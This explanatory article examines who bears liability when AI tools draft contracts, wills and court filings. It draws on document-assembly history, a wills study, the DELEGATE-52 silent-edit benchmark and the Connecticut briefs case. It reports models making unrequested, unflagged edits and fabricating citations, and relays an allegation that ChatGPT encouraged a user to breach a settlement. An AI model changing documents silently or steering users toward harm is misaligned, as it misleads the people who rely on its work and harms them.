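# Accountability when AI drafts binding legal documents

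## What is a binding legal document, and who could be answerable for a mistake in one?

A binding legal document is a text that creates or changes legal rights once somebody signs it, enacts it or enters it on a court's record. Contracts are the most common kind, and others include wills, local ordinances and court orders. Somebody writes the words of each document, and then somebody with the power to do so puts them into force.

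Until recently, people wrote binding legal documents themselves, even if they copied most of the text from older ones. Language models now do a growing share of the writing. A language model is an AI system that follows a user's instructions and writes text by predicting it from patterns learned in training. People use these models through drafting tools, which may be general chatbots such as ChatGPT or products made for lawyers. These tools produce a plausible contract in seconds, but if it contains a mistake, somebody will have to bear the cost. Several people and companies will have contributed to the text, and the law treats each of them differently.

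### Drafting and adopting

A draft has no legal force until someone adopts it. Christensen & Jensen's *Lawyers Still Matter* explains that a contract under Utah law needs an offer, an acceptance and consideration (something of value that each side gives), none of which depends on who or what wrote the text. A person making a will signs it, usually before witnesses; a council votes on an ordinance; and a judge signs an order.

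In *Generative Contracts*, Williams illustrates the two steps with a small sale. Alice wants to sell Bob a 2014 Honda Civic for $5,000, and neither is a lawyer. They ask ChatGPT, then running on the 2023 model GPT-4, for a bill of sale. They read it, ask for two changes and sign. Until they sign, either can reject the text.

*Artificial Incompetence* (2026), a student note in the *Southern California Law Review*, also argues that what counts is whether the parties agree to the terms when they conclude the contract, after the drafting is over. It considers two laypeople who sign a contract drafted by ChatGPT in legal language they do not understand. The note first suggests that they did agree, since they, not ChatGPT, gave their assent. Later, however, it allows that there may be no real agreement if the software did most of the legal work.

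The wavering is hard to reconcile with how courts treat signatures. Courts judge whether a party agreed by what that party showed the other side, an approach lawyers call the objective theory of contract. A party who signs therefore cannot normally escape the contract by saying they never read it, because, as LexisNexis' *Drafting Blunder* explains, the other side must be able to rely on the signature. Courts have long applied this even to people who cannot read, expecting them to have someone read the document to them. Someone who signs AI-written legalese without understanding it is in roughly the same position as someone who signs a lawyer's legalese without understanding it. Exceptions include cases where one side misrepresented the contents or both sides made the same mistake.

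The note makes a stronger case about software that also accepts the terms. Its example is a browser tool that clicks "I agree" on every website its owner visits, so no person ever sees the terms. That problem does not arise when two people sign a contract.

Authorship does matter when a term is ambiguous, because most courts read such a term against the side that wrote it. Christensen & Jensen describe a manufacturer that used AI to produce a confidentiality agreement full of ambiguous terms, which benefited the business owner on the other side. A column in Precision Farming Dealer argues that a contract written by AI has no drafter whose intentions a court could ask about, unless the person who typed the prompts counts as one. The columnist had found no ruling on the question. Treating that person as the drafter seems the natural answer, since their side chose the text and presented it as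 its own.

### The people in the chain

Seven kinds of people or organisation can stand between the first prompt and the loss.

- The model developer trains the language model. It could be answerable for releasing a defective product, or for giving legal advice without a licence.
- The tool maker develops or sells the drafting tool, sometimes on top of another company's model; Docusign, for example, built its contract summariser on OpenAI's technology. It could be answerable for a faulty product, for its advertising, and for whatever it promised its customers.
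- The lawyer or other drafter instructs the tool and passes on the result. A lawyer could owe the client damages and face professional discipline. A purchasing manager who does the same job answers mainly to an employer.
- The signer adopts the text, and has to perform it or pay for failing to.
- The other party has to perform its side too. It could also be answerable for misleading the signer about the contents, and in some cases for spotting a mistake and keeping quiet.
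- The insurer could have to pay for a lawyer's negligence or a company's loss, within the limits of the policy.
- The regulator, such as a bar association or a state's highest court, licenses and disciplines lawyers. It seldom compensates anybody, and is answerable for whether its rules protect the public.

With an ordinance or a court order, the council or the judge takes the signer's place. These documents bind people without their agreement, so they cannot protect themselves by refusing to sign.

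The AI system itself cannot be answerable because it cannot be sued or made to pay. *Artificial Incompetence* finds no precedent for holding a wholly non-human entity liable for harm to a person, and rejects the comparison with corporations because they act through human officers and employees. Christensen & Jensen retell the story of Petr, a business owner who paid damages after his AI-written contract turned out to be invalid because it lacked a signing clause.

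Malpractice and unauthorised practice of law come up constantly in disputes about this chain. Malpractice is a lawyer's negligence towards a client, for which the client can claim damages. Unauthorised practice of law means giving legal services without the required licence. Courts ban it to protect the public from untrained or unscrupulous people who are not subject to lawyers' professional discipline, according to the commentary in Legal Ethics Texas' *Texas Disciplinary Rules of Professional Conduct*. The boundary is unclear, since the Texas rule leaves the definition to the courts and the D.C. Bar notes that it varies from place to place.

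As of October 2026, a federal court in Illinois was still considering whether a chatbot's developer can cross that boundary. According to the insurer's account in Kalish's *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026), Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and signed a release. When she asked about reopening the case a year later, her lawyer told her that the release ruled it out. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT then encouraged her to try anyway, in breach of the settlement (Bloomberg Law, *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit*, 2026). It accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, among other wrongs. OpenAI responded that the complaint belongs with the people who misuse ChatGPT (Law360, *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, 2026).

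So far, the people closest to a document have tended to be the first to bear the consequences of a mistake in it. *When the Tool Breaks* (Litle, Morris and Das, 2026) describes an appeal in which a lawyer admitted that CoCounsel, a legal AI product from Thomson Reuters, had fabricated quotations and misdescribed cases. In April 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit removed the lawyer from the case and refused to pay him. His client, who was too poor to hire a lawyer, lost continuity of counsel. Nobody named Thomson Reuters in any proceeding, but a court disciplining its own lawyers has little reason to bring in a software company, so the case doesn't settle whether the lawyer or the client could have sued Thomson Reuters.

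The parties involved can also shift losses among themselves by contract. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) proposes that a vendor which uses AI to produce work should remain responsible for meeting the agreed specifications and for proper testing. The customer would bear the risk of its own data and instructions, of later changes, and of relying on work it had agreed to review. In drafting, the vendor would then be responsible for a clause that contradicts clear instructions, and the customer for one that follows from vague instructions, though an agreed review would complicate both cases. Buyers may have to negotiate hard for such terms. Mondaq's *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* advises them to insist on mutual limits on liability rather than limits that protect only the vendor.

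### Two kinds of bad clause

An erroneous clause is legally defective, factually wrong or inconsistent with the rest of the document. Christensen & Jensen describe an AI-written commercial contract that sent disputes to arbitration in São Paulo under nonexistent rules of the "American Chamber of Commerce" or the "Canadian Chamber of Commerce". AI can make the same kind of mistake in legislation. Cawley (2026), in *Reword this without sound[ing] like we broke the law*, relays a report that a city manager in Georgia used ChatGPT to draft a data centre ordinance that named a zoning district that does not exist.

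A misaligned clause may be valid but fail to serve the instructions or interests of the party it was meant for. Alice and Bob's first draft had one. Their prompt gave the names, the price and a description of the car, but did not mention warranties. ChatGPT added a clause selling the car "as is", which meant that Bob could not ask Alice to pay for later repairs. Such clauses are standard in used-car sales, but this one suited only Alice, and Bob found that out only because the pair asked ChatGPT what the clause meant. They replaced it with a 30-day warranty under which Alice would pay for repairs up to $1,000.

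Erroneous clauses are easier to catch than misaligned ones, at least in principle. A reader who knows nothing about the deal can still check whether an arbitration body has published rules. To catch a misaligned clause, a reader has to know what the client wanted, and the client may never have written that down. Aabid Farouk, a commercial lawyer interviewed in *Why AI-drafted contracts are creating new risks for legal leaders* (Robbie, 2026), describes receiving polished documents from clients with clauses that put those clients in a bad position. Often the client does not mention that AI wrote them.

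Lawyers made both kinds of mistake long before language models. *When to Praise the Machine* (2018) lists legally insufficient wording and failure to carry out the client's intent among the common faults in lawyers' drafting of complex agreements.

### A worked example: the missing carve-out

In an invented example, a customer buys software from a supplier for five years at $200,000 a year, or $1,000,000 in total. The customer is willing to accept a liability cap, a clause that limits how much one party can recover from the other. It wants the supplier's liability capped at $1,000,000, with a carve-out (an exception) so that the cap does not apply to data breaches.

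The customer's lawyer produces the contract with a drafting tool. The draft caps the supplier's liability at the fees for the last 12 months, which come to $200,000, and omits the carve-out. Nobody on either side notices the omission, and both parties sign.

In year three the supplier suffers a data breach for which it is responsible, and the customer loses $3,000,000. The signed text lets the customer recover $200,000, which leaves a gap of $2,800,000. The draft departed from the customer's wishes in two ways, and they did not contribute equally to that gap:

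| Wording of the clause | Customer recovers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 cap, data breaches uncapped (what the customer wanted) | $3,000,000 | $0 |
| $1,000,000 cap, no carve-out | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 12 months' fees, data breaches uncapped | $3,000,000 | $0 |
| 12 months' fees, no carve-out (what both sides signed) | $200,000 | $2,800,000 |

The missing carve-out causes most of the harm. If a reviewer had corrected only the low cap, the customer would still have been $2,000,000 short, while restoring the carve-out alone would have eliminated the shortfall. The clause is misaligned, but someone unfamiliar with the deal could not find an error in it, because a cap at a year's fees is an ordinary term that the supplier's lawyer would have been happy with.

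What each side knew before signing can affect whether a court would correct the text and whom the customer could pursue for the money. The example therefore has two versions with the same contract, breach and figures.

In version A, before the lawyer opened the drafting tool, the two companies had agreed by email to a $1,000,000 cap and to leave data breaches uncapped. The signed contract matches neither side's understanding of the deal.

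Version B has no such emails. The customer told its own lawyer what it wanted, and the lawyer told nobody else. The supplier received a draft with a 12-month cap and no carve-out, believed it was the customer's offer, and signed.

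## What did forty years of document assembly show about errors and blame?

Software was producing wills and contracts decades before language models could. The older method, document assembly, applies rules to a user's answers to build a document from fixed, human-written text. Assembled documents still contain errors even though the software writes no sentences of its own, and since the 1990s regulators and customers have gone to court over whether companies may sell such documents.

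### How document assembly works

Someone who knows the law writes a template containing every clause that any user might need. The author marks the words that change from user to user, such as names, as variables, and attaches conditions that determine when the software includes clauses that suit only some people. The author then writes a questionnaire to collect the information needed to fill in the variables and apply the conditions.

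This invented template for a will is much shorter than a real one. Curly brackets mark the variables.

| Clause | Text | Include if the user is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I, {name}, revoke all my earlier wills. | Anyone |
| 2 | I appoint {executor} as my executor. | Anyone |
| 3 | I give everything I own to {spouse}, if {spouse} survives me. | Married |
| 4 | If I leave no surviving spouse, I give everything I own equally to my surviving children or, if there are none, to {charity}. | A parent |
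| 5 | I give everything I own to {friend} or, if {friend} dies before me, to {charity}. | Single, with no children |

Maria is married to Tom and has no children. The software asks for her name, her executor (the person who will carry out the will), whether she is married and, because she is, her husband's name. When she answers that she has no children, it skips the remaining questions. It then checks the conditions, keeps clauses 1 to 3, drops clauses 4 and 5, and replaces the variables with her answers. Everyone who gives the same answers gets the same text, whereas a language model may word the document differently each time it gets the same request.

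Document assembly goes back to the 1970s, when the American Bar Foundation, a research institute, built a prototype that assembled wills, trusts and complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) by questioning the user. *Automating the Legal Reasoning Process* (Sprowl, 1979) reported that the prototype was undergoing field tests. HotDocs, a program that grew out of a research project at Brigham Young University's law school, later became the market leader. *Substantive Legal Software Quality* (Lauritsen and Steenhuis, 2019) reported that more than half a million copies had been distributed. HotDocs was also the main engine behind LawHelp Interactive, a free service for people without lawyers that was used nearly a million times in 2018.

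LegalZoom sold assembled documents to the public online. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri described the process in *Janson v. Legalzoom.com, Inc* (2011). A customer answered a questionnaire, sometimes with an on-screen hint about how most people had answered. An employee checked the answers for spelling and consistency, and the software put them into a template that lawyers had written. After a second check of page breaks and other formatting, LegalZoom mailed the unsigned document to the customer, who could sign it, take it to a lawyer or ignore it. No employee advised the customer on whether it was the right document, and LegalZoom threatened to dismiss employees who gave legal advice.

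### How assembled documents go wrong

Maria's will looks complete, but if Tom dies before her, no clause gives her property to anybody, and the default inheritance rules decide who gets it. The template has a missing branch, meaning it lacks the right text for a certain combination of answers. Its author wrote a fallback for parents and for single people but forgot married couples without children.

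Some mistakes in a document template appear only with a particular combination of answers, so somebody has to try that combination to find them. Two yes-or-no questions produce four combinations, which a careful author can check by hand. Ten produce 1,024, and twenty produce more than a million. For this reason, Lauritsen and Steenhuis, who both build legal software, consider a complete check infeasible. Automated tests help, but they mostly catch errors the author has already thought of. Legal experts also find it hard to check rules written in unfamiliar code, and programmers find it hard to explain the code to them.

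Other mistakes are in the text itself. If clause 4 misstated the law, it would do so for every parent who used the template. A sound template can also become wrong when the law changes, and nonprofit projects often have no money to update it.

A human drafter's mistakes are usually one-offs, such as a misspelt name in one will and a forgotten gift in another. Suppose a lawyer makes a serious mistake in 2% of wills, and a template has a 2% chance of containing a mistake that reaches every customer. Over 1,000 wills, each produces 20 bad ones on average. The lawyer's total will nearly always be near 20, while the template will usually produce none and occasionally 1,000.

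An error in a template can affect many customers, which makes it more dangerous than an error in a single document, but it is also easier to fix because one correction protects every later customer. The correction doesn't help people who have already signed. Their wills stay wrong until they make new ones, and the mistake may go unnoticed until they die.

The user can also give a wrong answer. If Maria has separated from Tom but not divorced him, and answers that she is single, the software will produce a will for a single woman. LegalZoom's employees looked for inconsistent names and addresses, and would have had no reason to question her answer. A lawyer talking to her might have asked a follow-up question. Lauritsen and Steenhuis also warn that people may use a program that was never meant for their situation, because nothing screens them out.

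### The 2011 wills study

It is unclear how often these problems occurred. Lauritsen and Steenhuis asked in 2019 whether legal software had a serious quality problem and answered, "We don't really know." The best comparison available to them was eight years old and covered only wills in England and Wales.

For *Understanding the consumer experience of will-writing services*, IFF Research recruited real consumers to buy wills and report on the experience. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, commissioned the study with three other bodies. Each shopper also filled in a questionnaire about their family, property and wishes. A solicitor and a specialist will-writer then used those answers to judge whether each will was legally valid and met the customer's needs. If they disagreed, three more assessors reviewed the will and the majority decided.

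| Who produced the will | Wills assessed | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solicitor | 41 | 9 | 22% |
| Specialist will-writer | 24 | 5 | 21% |
| Bank or affiliate group, such as a trade union | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Customer, with a paper pack | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Customer, with an online service | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| All | 101 | 26 | 26% |

Online wills failed twice as often as solicitors' wills, but cost £29 on average against £145. The samples are small, and if the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap in failure rates at least this large about one time in eight. The figures also combine failures caused by bad templates with those caused by customers' wrong answers, so they do not measure the software alone.

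More than one in five wills written by solicitors failed, and simple wills failed almost as often as complex ones. The assessors suggested that many mistakes came from will providers pasting in unsuitable standard clauses. If so, human drafters were reusing text much as the software did, but without fixed rules for choosing it.

Most failures were about how well the will fit the client. Of the 26 failed wills, 24 fell short on quality and 8 were legally invalid, with some failing on both counts. One client wanted everything to go to her child immediately and outright, but her will set up a trust for several possible beneficiaries. The assessors could recognise this misaligned clause only because the client had written down what she wanted. Wills also often had Maria's kind of problem, failing to provide for a beneficiary dying first.

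Customers rarely noticed when a will was bad. In IFF's separate survey of 500 people who had recently bought wills, 79% were satisfied with the quality, as were 71% of those who had made their own. One shopper with an online will liked its "fancy scroll work and fonts". A provider that waits for complaints is therefore likely to miss most of its bad wills.

The Legal Services Board blamed both solicitors and unregulated will-writers. In July 2011 it opened a formal investigation into will-writing, its first under its statutory powers (Legal Services Board, *LSB Announces First Statutory Investigation Into Will Writing*, 2011).

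### Who got the blame

In American disputes about form software, regulators and customers mostly asked whether the seller was practising law without a licence, a question that does not depend on the quality of any particular document.

The Texas Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee sued Parsons Technology over Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that offered legal forms and wills with instructions for completing them, according to Quimbee's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*. In January 1999 a federal district court ruled that selling the program was practising law and banned two versions from sale in Texas. The state legislature then exempted software that clearly and conspicuously states that it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice. In June the Fifth Circuit vacated the ban because of the new law, in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons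 Technology Inc* (1999). The seller could now meet the legal requirement by adding a disclaimer, without improving the wills.

In 2002, Jayson Reynoso paid $219 to use a bankruptcy website run by Frankfort Digital Services, according to the Ninth Circuit's 2007 opinion in *In Re Jayson Reynoso*. The site advertised an "expert system" with knowledge of the law. It chose his exemptions (the rules that let a bankrupt person keep some property) and decided which information went on which form. It also generated a statement for him to sign under penalty of perjury, declaring that he had prepared everything himself and that nobody had given him legal advice. The service came to light when a bankruptcy trustee noticed errors in his petition.

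The Ninth Circuit held Frankfort responsible, even though no employee had dealt with Reynoso. It found that the company had practised law without a licence by advertising legal expertise and then giving personalised, if automated, advice. The court upheld fines, a ban on preparing bankruptcy petitions in Northern California, refunds of all fees that customers there had paid over the previous year, and a referral for damages based on Frankfort's deceptive conduct. But it declined to say whether software alone could practise law, so a company that advertised modestly and sold honest forms could not be sure whether it was practising law.

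One LegalZoom advertisement told customers that after a few questions "LegalZoom takes over", while a disclaimer said that LegalZoom was not a law firm. Todd Janson, who had paid $121.95 for a will, and other Missouri customers sued, although they had never believed that they were getting legal advice. LegalZoom argued that it provided self-help, but the judge refused to end the case on that basis. LegalZoom did win on patent and trademark applications, because federal law overrides state rules on the unauthorised practice of law in those areas.

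Balasubramani (2011), in *Missouri Federal Court Says LegalZoom Could be Engaged in the Unauthorized Practice*, quotes the court's central reasoning that a computer cannot prepare a legal document unless a person programs it to apply legal principles, and "it is that human input that creates the legal document." On this view, LegalZoom used the software to do what a lawyer does by interviewing a client. It is easy to trace the words back to a person when people wrote every clause and condition, but much harder when a language model chooses the words.

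Balasubramani finds the court's distinction between forms and questionnaires weak. Blank forms were lawful, and perhaps so was a large library of forms with notes on choosing between them, and a questionnaire makes the same choice for the customer. One answer is that customers who choose a form themselves know there is a choice. Maria never saw clauses 4 and 5, so nothing prompted her to ask what would happen if Tom died first.

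The court left the question of LegalZoom's exact role for trial, but the case settled. According to Bloomberg BNA's *LegalZoom Fought the North Carolina Bar and LegalZoom Won*, LegalZoom paid the customers' legal fees and changed parts of its site for Missouri, and it paid $20,000 in costs in a separate dispute in Washington State.

North Carolina produced the most detailed settlement. In 2008 a committee of the North Carolina State Bar wrote to LegalZoom that it had probable cause to believe the company was practising law without a licence. LegalZoom largely ignored the letter, but sued the bar after the bar refused to register the company's prepaid legal plan in 2010. They settled in October 2015, on terms set out in the North Carolina Business Court's *LegalZoom.com, Inc. v. N.C. State Bar* (2015). LegalZoom could operate if customers could see the blank template or the finished document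 before buying, and if a North Carolina lawyer had reviewed every template.

LegalZoom (2015) announced that the agreement required no "material changes" to its business. The company was describing its own settlement, but the terms support its claim, since they required LegalZoom to "continue" these practices. The bar had made these safeguards, which the company said it could already accept, conditions of doing business.

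In 2016 the North Carolina General Assembly wrote similar conditions into law for all such websites. Its *G.S. 84-2.2* also requires providers to state that the forms do not replace a lawyer's advice and to disclose their legal name and address. Providers must register before they start and renew every year, according to the North Carolina State Bar's *Website Document Providers*.

### What the disputes left open

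These cases settled much about how a company could sell assembled documents, but the courts did not decide who pays when one contains a bad clause. The money paid was mostly fines, fees and costs. LegalZoom offered dissatisfied customers a refund for 60 days, but a flaw in a will may not come to light until decades later. Even a full refund of Janson's $121.95 could be far less than a failed will would cost a family.

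Lauritsen and Steenhuis describe software providers who offered document assembly programs "as is" and told people to use them at their own risk. These providers assumed they were safe from liability because authors and publishers of do-it-yourself books are generally not liable for misinformation in them. But a book's reader chooses a form and fills it in, while assembly software does both, so a court might not treat the two alike. Lawsuits against AI companies may revive the comparison.

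In LawNext's *Unauthorized Help* (2024), Marc Lauritsen defends the comparison with books in another context, restating his view that most software applications are works of authorship and that governments cannot suppress them without violating free expression. The judge in Janson rejected LegalZoom's free-speech defence. Even if Lauritsen is correct, a right to publish software would not necessarily protect its publisher from paying for the harm the software does.

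North Carolina law requires each provider to keep its reviewing lawyers' names on file and to give them to customers on written request, but it leaves those lawyers' responsibility unclear. The law does not define a review. NCBarBlog's *Contemplations on An Act to Further Define Practice of Law Requirements* points out that the lawyer need not have written, approved or even criticised the template, and that the law does not specify what the lawyer owes the customer or the provider.

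The law requires review of every part of the template that might appear in a finished document, but it does not mention the conditions that determine which parts appear. A lawyer could review all five clauses of Maria's template, find nothing wrong with any of them, and still miss the gap that leaves her property without an heir if Tom dies first.

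## How does a language model draft a clause, and how does it go wrong?

Somebody wrote every clause that could have appeared in Maria's will, so a careful reader of the template could have noticed that one was missing. A language model doesn't work from a fixed list of clauses, so the same instruction can produce a sound clause one day and a faulty one the next.

### From instruction to clause

Suppose that the customer's lawyer in the missing carve-out example types: "Draft a five-year software supply agreement for the customer at $200,000 a year, with a cap on the supplier's liability." This instruction is the prompt. The drafting tool may add other material before it passes the request to the model:

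- the tool maker's own instructions, which users rarely see, such as an order to write in formal legal style
- a template, if the lawyer's firm has a standard contract
- the customer's playbook, a written list of clauses that it prefers, accepts as a fallback, or refuses
- the supplier's draft, if there is one, in which case the model edits a document that the other side wrote

The tool joins all of this into one long text, and the model writes what comes next. The model works only from that text and the patterns it learned in training. If the customer mentioned data breaches to its lawyer on the phone and nobody typed that in, the conversation cannot affect the draft.

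*Contractual Deepfakes* (Mik, 2026) describes how a language model writes. The model computes P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁), the probability of each possible next word given all the words so far. It picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats. (Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Most tools allow some randomness in the choice, so the wording can vary between runs.

In this invented illustration, the model has just written "The supplier's total liability shall not exceed":

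| Possible continuation | Probability with the prompt alone | Probability with a playbook that asks for a cap at total fees |
|---|---|---|
| the fees paid in the previous 12 months | 75% | 4% |
| the total fees payable under this agreement | 15% | 93% |
| anything else | 10% | 3% |

After the model writes the amount, a full stop may be the most likely thing to come next. The model will add "except for data breaches" only if something in the prompt, the playbook or the training makes those words more likely than a full stop. It may omit this carve-out even if the lawyer explicitly asks for it because, as Mik points out, models sometimes ignore the prompt and reproduce familiar patterns.

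Lawyers rarely stop at the first draft. They might ask for a shorter payment clause, then a new start date, then different names for the parties. Some tools replace only the relevant words, while others have the model rewrite the whole document each time, so any clause can change. If a contract has 60 clauses and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming out wrong in a rewrite, then 20 rewrites create 1,200 chances for a mistake, and the probability of at least one is about 70%.

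### Six ways to get a clause wrong

The sample wording below is invented. All the examples except the third and the last come from the software contract.

| Failure | Sample wording | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | "Except under clause 14.3 (Data Breaches), the supplier's liability shall not exceed $1,000,000." | The contract ends at clause 12, so the carve-out points to nothing. |
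| Omitted carve-out | "The supplier's liability shall not exceed $1,000,000." | The customer wanted data breaches uncapped. |
| Wrong jurisdiction | "The seller disclaims the implied warranty of merchantability." | This is American wording in a sale of machinery under English law, which implies a "condition" of satisfactory quality. Disclaiming a warranty may not remove it. |
| Clash with a definition | "The supplier's liability shall not exceed the Fees for the full five years." | The contract defines "Fees" as the amount payable in the current year, so the cap could be $1,000,000 or $200,000. |
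| Language that favours the other side | "The supplier shall use reasonable efforts to keep customer data secure." | The customer wanted "shall keep". Now it has to prove that the supplier's efforts were poor. |
| Unenforceable term | "If the customer pays any invoice late, it shall pay the supplier $500,000." | English and American courts refuse to enforce penalties out of proportion to the harm. |

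Several of these failures start with missing information. If the prompt does not name the governing law, the model is likely to follow the most common wording in its training text. Many of the English-language contracts available online are American, partly because US securities rules make listed companies publish their important ones. Published software terms also tend to come from suppliers, whose lawyers prefer "reasonable efforts". The problem is worse if the model starts from the supplier's draft, because that wording stays unless somebody asks for a change.

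Invented references and clashes with definitions arise because a clause has to match text many pages away. For example, a draft may refer to a clause 14.3 that was in the template until an earlier edit removed it. Lawyers make this mistake too, and ordinary proofreading software can find references to missing clauses.

The penalty clause is different because the tool did what the user asked. A lawyer asked for the same term would normally warn the client that a court might not enforce it. A chatbot can give that warning in its reply, but a tool that returns only a finished document may have nowhere to put it.

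### Does the tool favour some clients?

A model's output may also depend on who the client is. For *Artificial Incompetence*, law student Carly Snell used ChatGPT to help fictitious clients negotiate a standard commercial property lease. Snell compared its advice to an individual with its advice to a small private corporation, a large public corporation and a nonprofit. ChatGPT recommended renegotiation less often to the individual, and recommended smaller changes.

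Snell interprets this as discrimination and urges professionals to hesitate before using such tools in drafting and negotiation until it is fixed. Those are broad conclusions to draw from one chatbot and one kind of lease, and the experiment had no correct answer to compare the advice with. A large company usually has more bargaining power than an individual, so advising it to push harder could be sensible. This explanation works less well for the small corporation, which may be one person's business.

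The experiment measured negotiating advice, so it does not show that ChatGPT would write a worse clause for an individual. A playbook would probably reduce any such effect by specifying what the client will accept. But individuals seldom have playbooks, and they are less likely to have a lawyer who would notice weak advice.

### Silent edits

A silent edit is a change that a drafting tool makes without being asked and without pointing it out. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (April 2026), Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville measured how much damage such changes do over many rounds of editing. Their test, DELEGATE-52, covers 19 models and 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

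Checking every edit by hand would have been very expensive, so the researchers used pairs of edits in which the second undoes the first. In one pair, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger. The model gets each instruction in a new session, with no memory of the previous one. Ten pairs make 20 interactions, and nobody corrects the model's work between them.

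The researchers then compared the final document with the original, using a program written for each field that gives a perfect match a score of 100. The program for recipes gives 40% of the score to ingredients, 40% to steps and 20% to tips. Changing 200g of butter to 800g lowers the score a lot, but writing 0.2kg instead of 200g does not lower it.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with at least one critical failure |
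|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-4o (an older model) | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The first three, the frontier models of the time, lost about 25 points on average, compared with about 50 across all 19 models. Laban and colleagues called a model ready for a field if it still scored at least 98 after 20 interactions. Most models met that standard only in Python programming. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, met it in 11 of the 52 fields.

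The finding that frontier models corrupt 25% of a document's content refers to an average loss of score, not to one clause in four, and the damage was very uneven. Critical failures, defined as losses of at least 10 points in a single round trip, accounted for more than 80% of the total loss for every model. In many other rounds the models reproduced the document almost perfectly. The arithmetic above assumes a small, steady risk per clause, so it doesn't reflect this unevenness. If a lawyer checks the first three edits and finds no errors, that is little evidence that the next 17 are correct.

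Better models also made mistakes that were harder to see. The weakest models mostly deleted content, which makes a document visibly shorter. For the Claude models, only about a quarter of the loss came from deletion, and the rest came from content that was still there but wrong. In a contract, that could mean a liability clause with the wrong number in it rather than a missing one.

Long contracts are likely to fare worse. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000 tokens (roughly 7,500 words), and many commercial contracts are longer than that. Removing irrelevant attachments raised its score on the main test from 71.5 to 77.8.

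Still, the 25% figure is a poor estimate for contracts. The researchers ran the length test on lists such as calendars and ledgers. On the wider benchmark, models did better with repetitive, structured text than with ordinary prose, and contracts have features of both. Many of the edits reorganised a whole document, whereas a typical contract edit might change 30 days to 45. Lawyers also usually read some of the text between rounds. The test is better evidence that longer documents, more rounds and more clutter make the damage worse.

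The benefit of better tools is less clear. When Laban and colleagues let four GPT models edit files and run code, the models scored about 6 points lower on average than without those tools. The setup was basic, though, and the models often rewrote whole files anyway. Microsoft's follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test and puts the loss for strong models at 19% to 34%. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checking steps and specialised software, but gives no figures. Laban similarly said in IT Brew's *What does that mean for the IT pros building agents?* that the results "do not reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction."

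Models are also improving quickly. The score after 20 interactions rose from 14.7 to 71.5 between OpenAI GPT models released 16 months apart. Models released since April probably do better.

### The Connecticut briefs

Silent edits have already appeared in a case before Connecticut's highest court, in which a landlord was trying to evict a Middletown tenant who had objected to a rent increase. Government Technology's *Connecticut Supreme Court Asked to Dismiss Case Due to AI* reports that Yale law students helped write a brief pointing out that the landlord's lawyers had quoted a phrase found in neither the case they cited nor any other.

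The landlord's lawyer, Ian Gottlieb, had to explain the errors to the court in Gottlieb, Rosenberg and Small's *Memorandum* (2026). He said that he did his research on Lexis, a standard legal database, and then used ChatGPT to organise and format the brief, remove repetition and meet the word limit. He had not noticed that "AI had intuitively made changes to the brief". Read (2026), in *Attys Regret Unnoticed ChatGPT Errors In Conn. Court Filings*, reported that the lawyers said ChatGPT had altered legal arguments as well as citations.

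In August 2026, the court found that ChatGPT had added or changed citations without Gottlieb's knowledge, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT вигадав судові рішення, а адвокат подав їх до суду* (2026), which relays a Hartford Courant report. The court held that lawyers remain personally responsible for the accuracy of what they file, however errors arise. It ordered Gottlieb to take six hours of legal education, including three on generative AI, and told him and his firm to donate $1,000 each to an organisation that trains lawyers in the technology. It attributed seven errors to negligence, according to Law360's *Conn. Justices Order Education For Atty Who Missed AI Flubs*.

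Gottlieb gave this account of how the errors arose, and a lawyer caught citing invented cases has an obvious reason to prefer it to admitting that no research was done. But the court accepted it, and it fits what DELEGATE-52 found. In another case, the law firm Buchalter gave a related explanation, telling the court that one of its lawyers, David Bernstein, was responsible for two invented citations but had not intended to use Microsoft Copilot for legal research.

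Connecticut's judges now require anyone filing court papers to verify AI-generated citations independently, as Mealey's reported in *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Anybody can check a citation by looking up the case, as the Yale students did. But no database would show that a liability cap had changed from $1,000,000 to $100,000, so somebody has to compare the new draft with the old one or remember what the parties agreed to.

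### Do models only imitate contracts?

Mik, a law professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, thinks language models have a more basic problem than unreliable editing. A contract is an agreement about a particular transaction, and the document only records that agreement. Models learn how words relate to each other but not to the world. Mik calls their output a "contractual deepfake", a document that resembles a contract because it strings together popular phrases. It may contradict itself, or be enforceable but wrong for the deal.

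Mik accepts that such a document can bind the people who sign it, but argues that a "viable" contract must also suit the transaction and comply with the relevant law. In Mik's view, an AI draft is worth having only if fixing it takes less work than traditional drafting.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that models cannot reason or use context. Mik's own introduction mentions that models solve maths problems and pass bar exams. Even GPT-4 could rewrite Alice and Bob's bill of sale once they asked for a warranty.

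At first, GPT-4 lacked information about what the pair wanted. A junior lawyer given the same one-line instruction would have lacked it too, but would probably have asked. A drafting tool can also ask questions before it writes, if its maker designs it to. That would bring the tool closer to Mik's standard, but wouldn't settle whether it understands anything.

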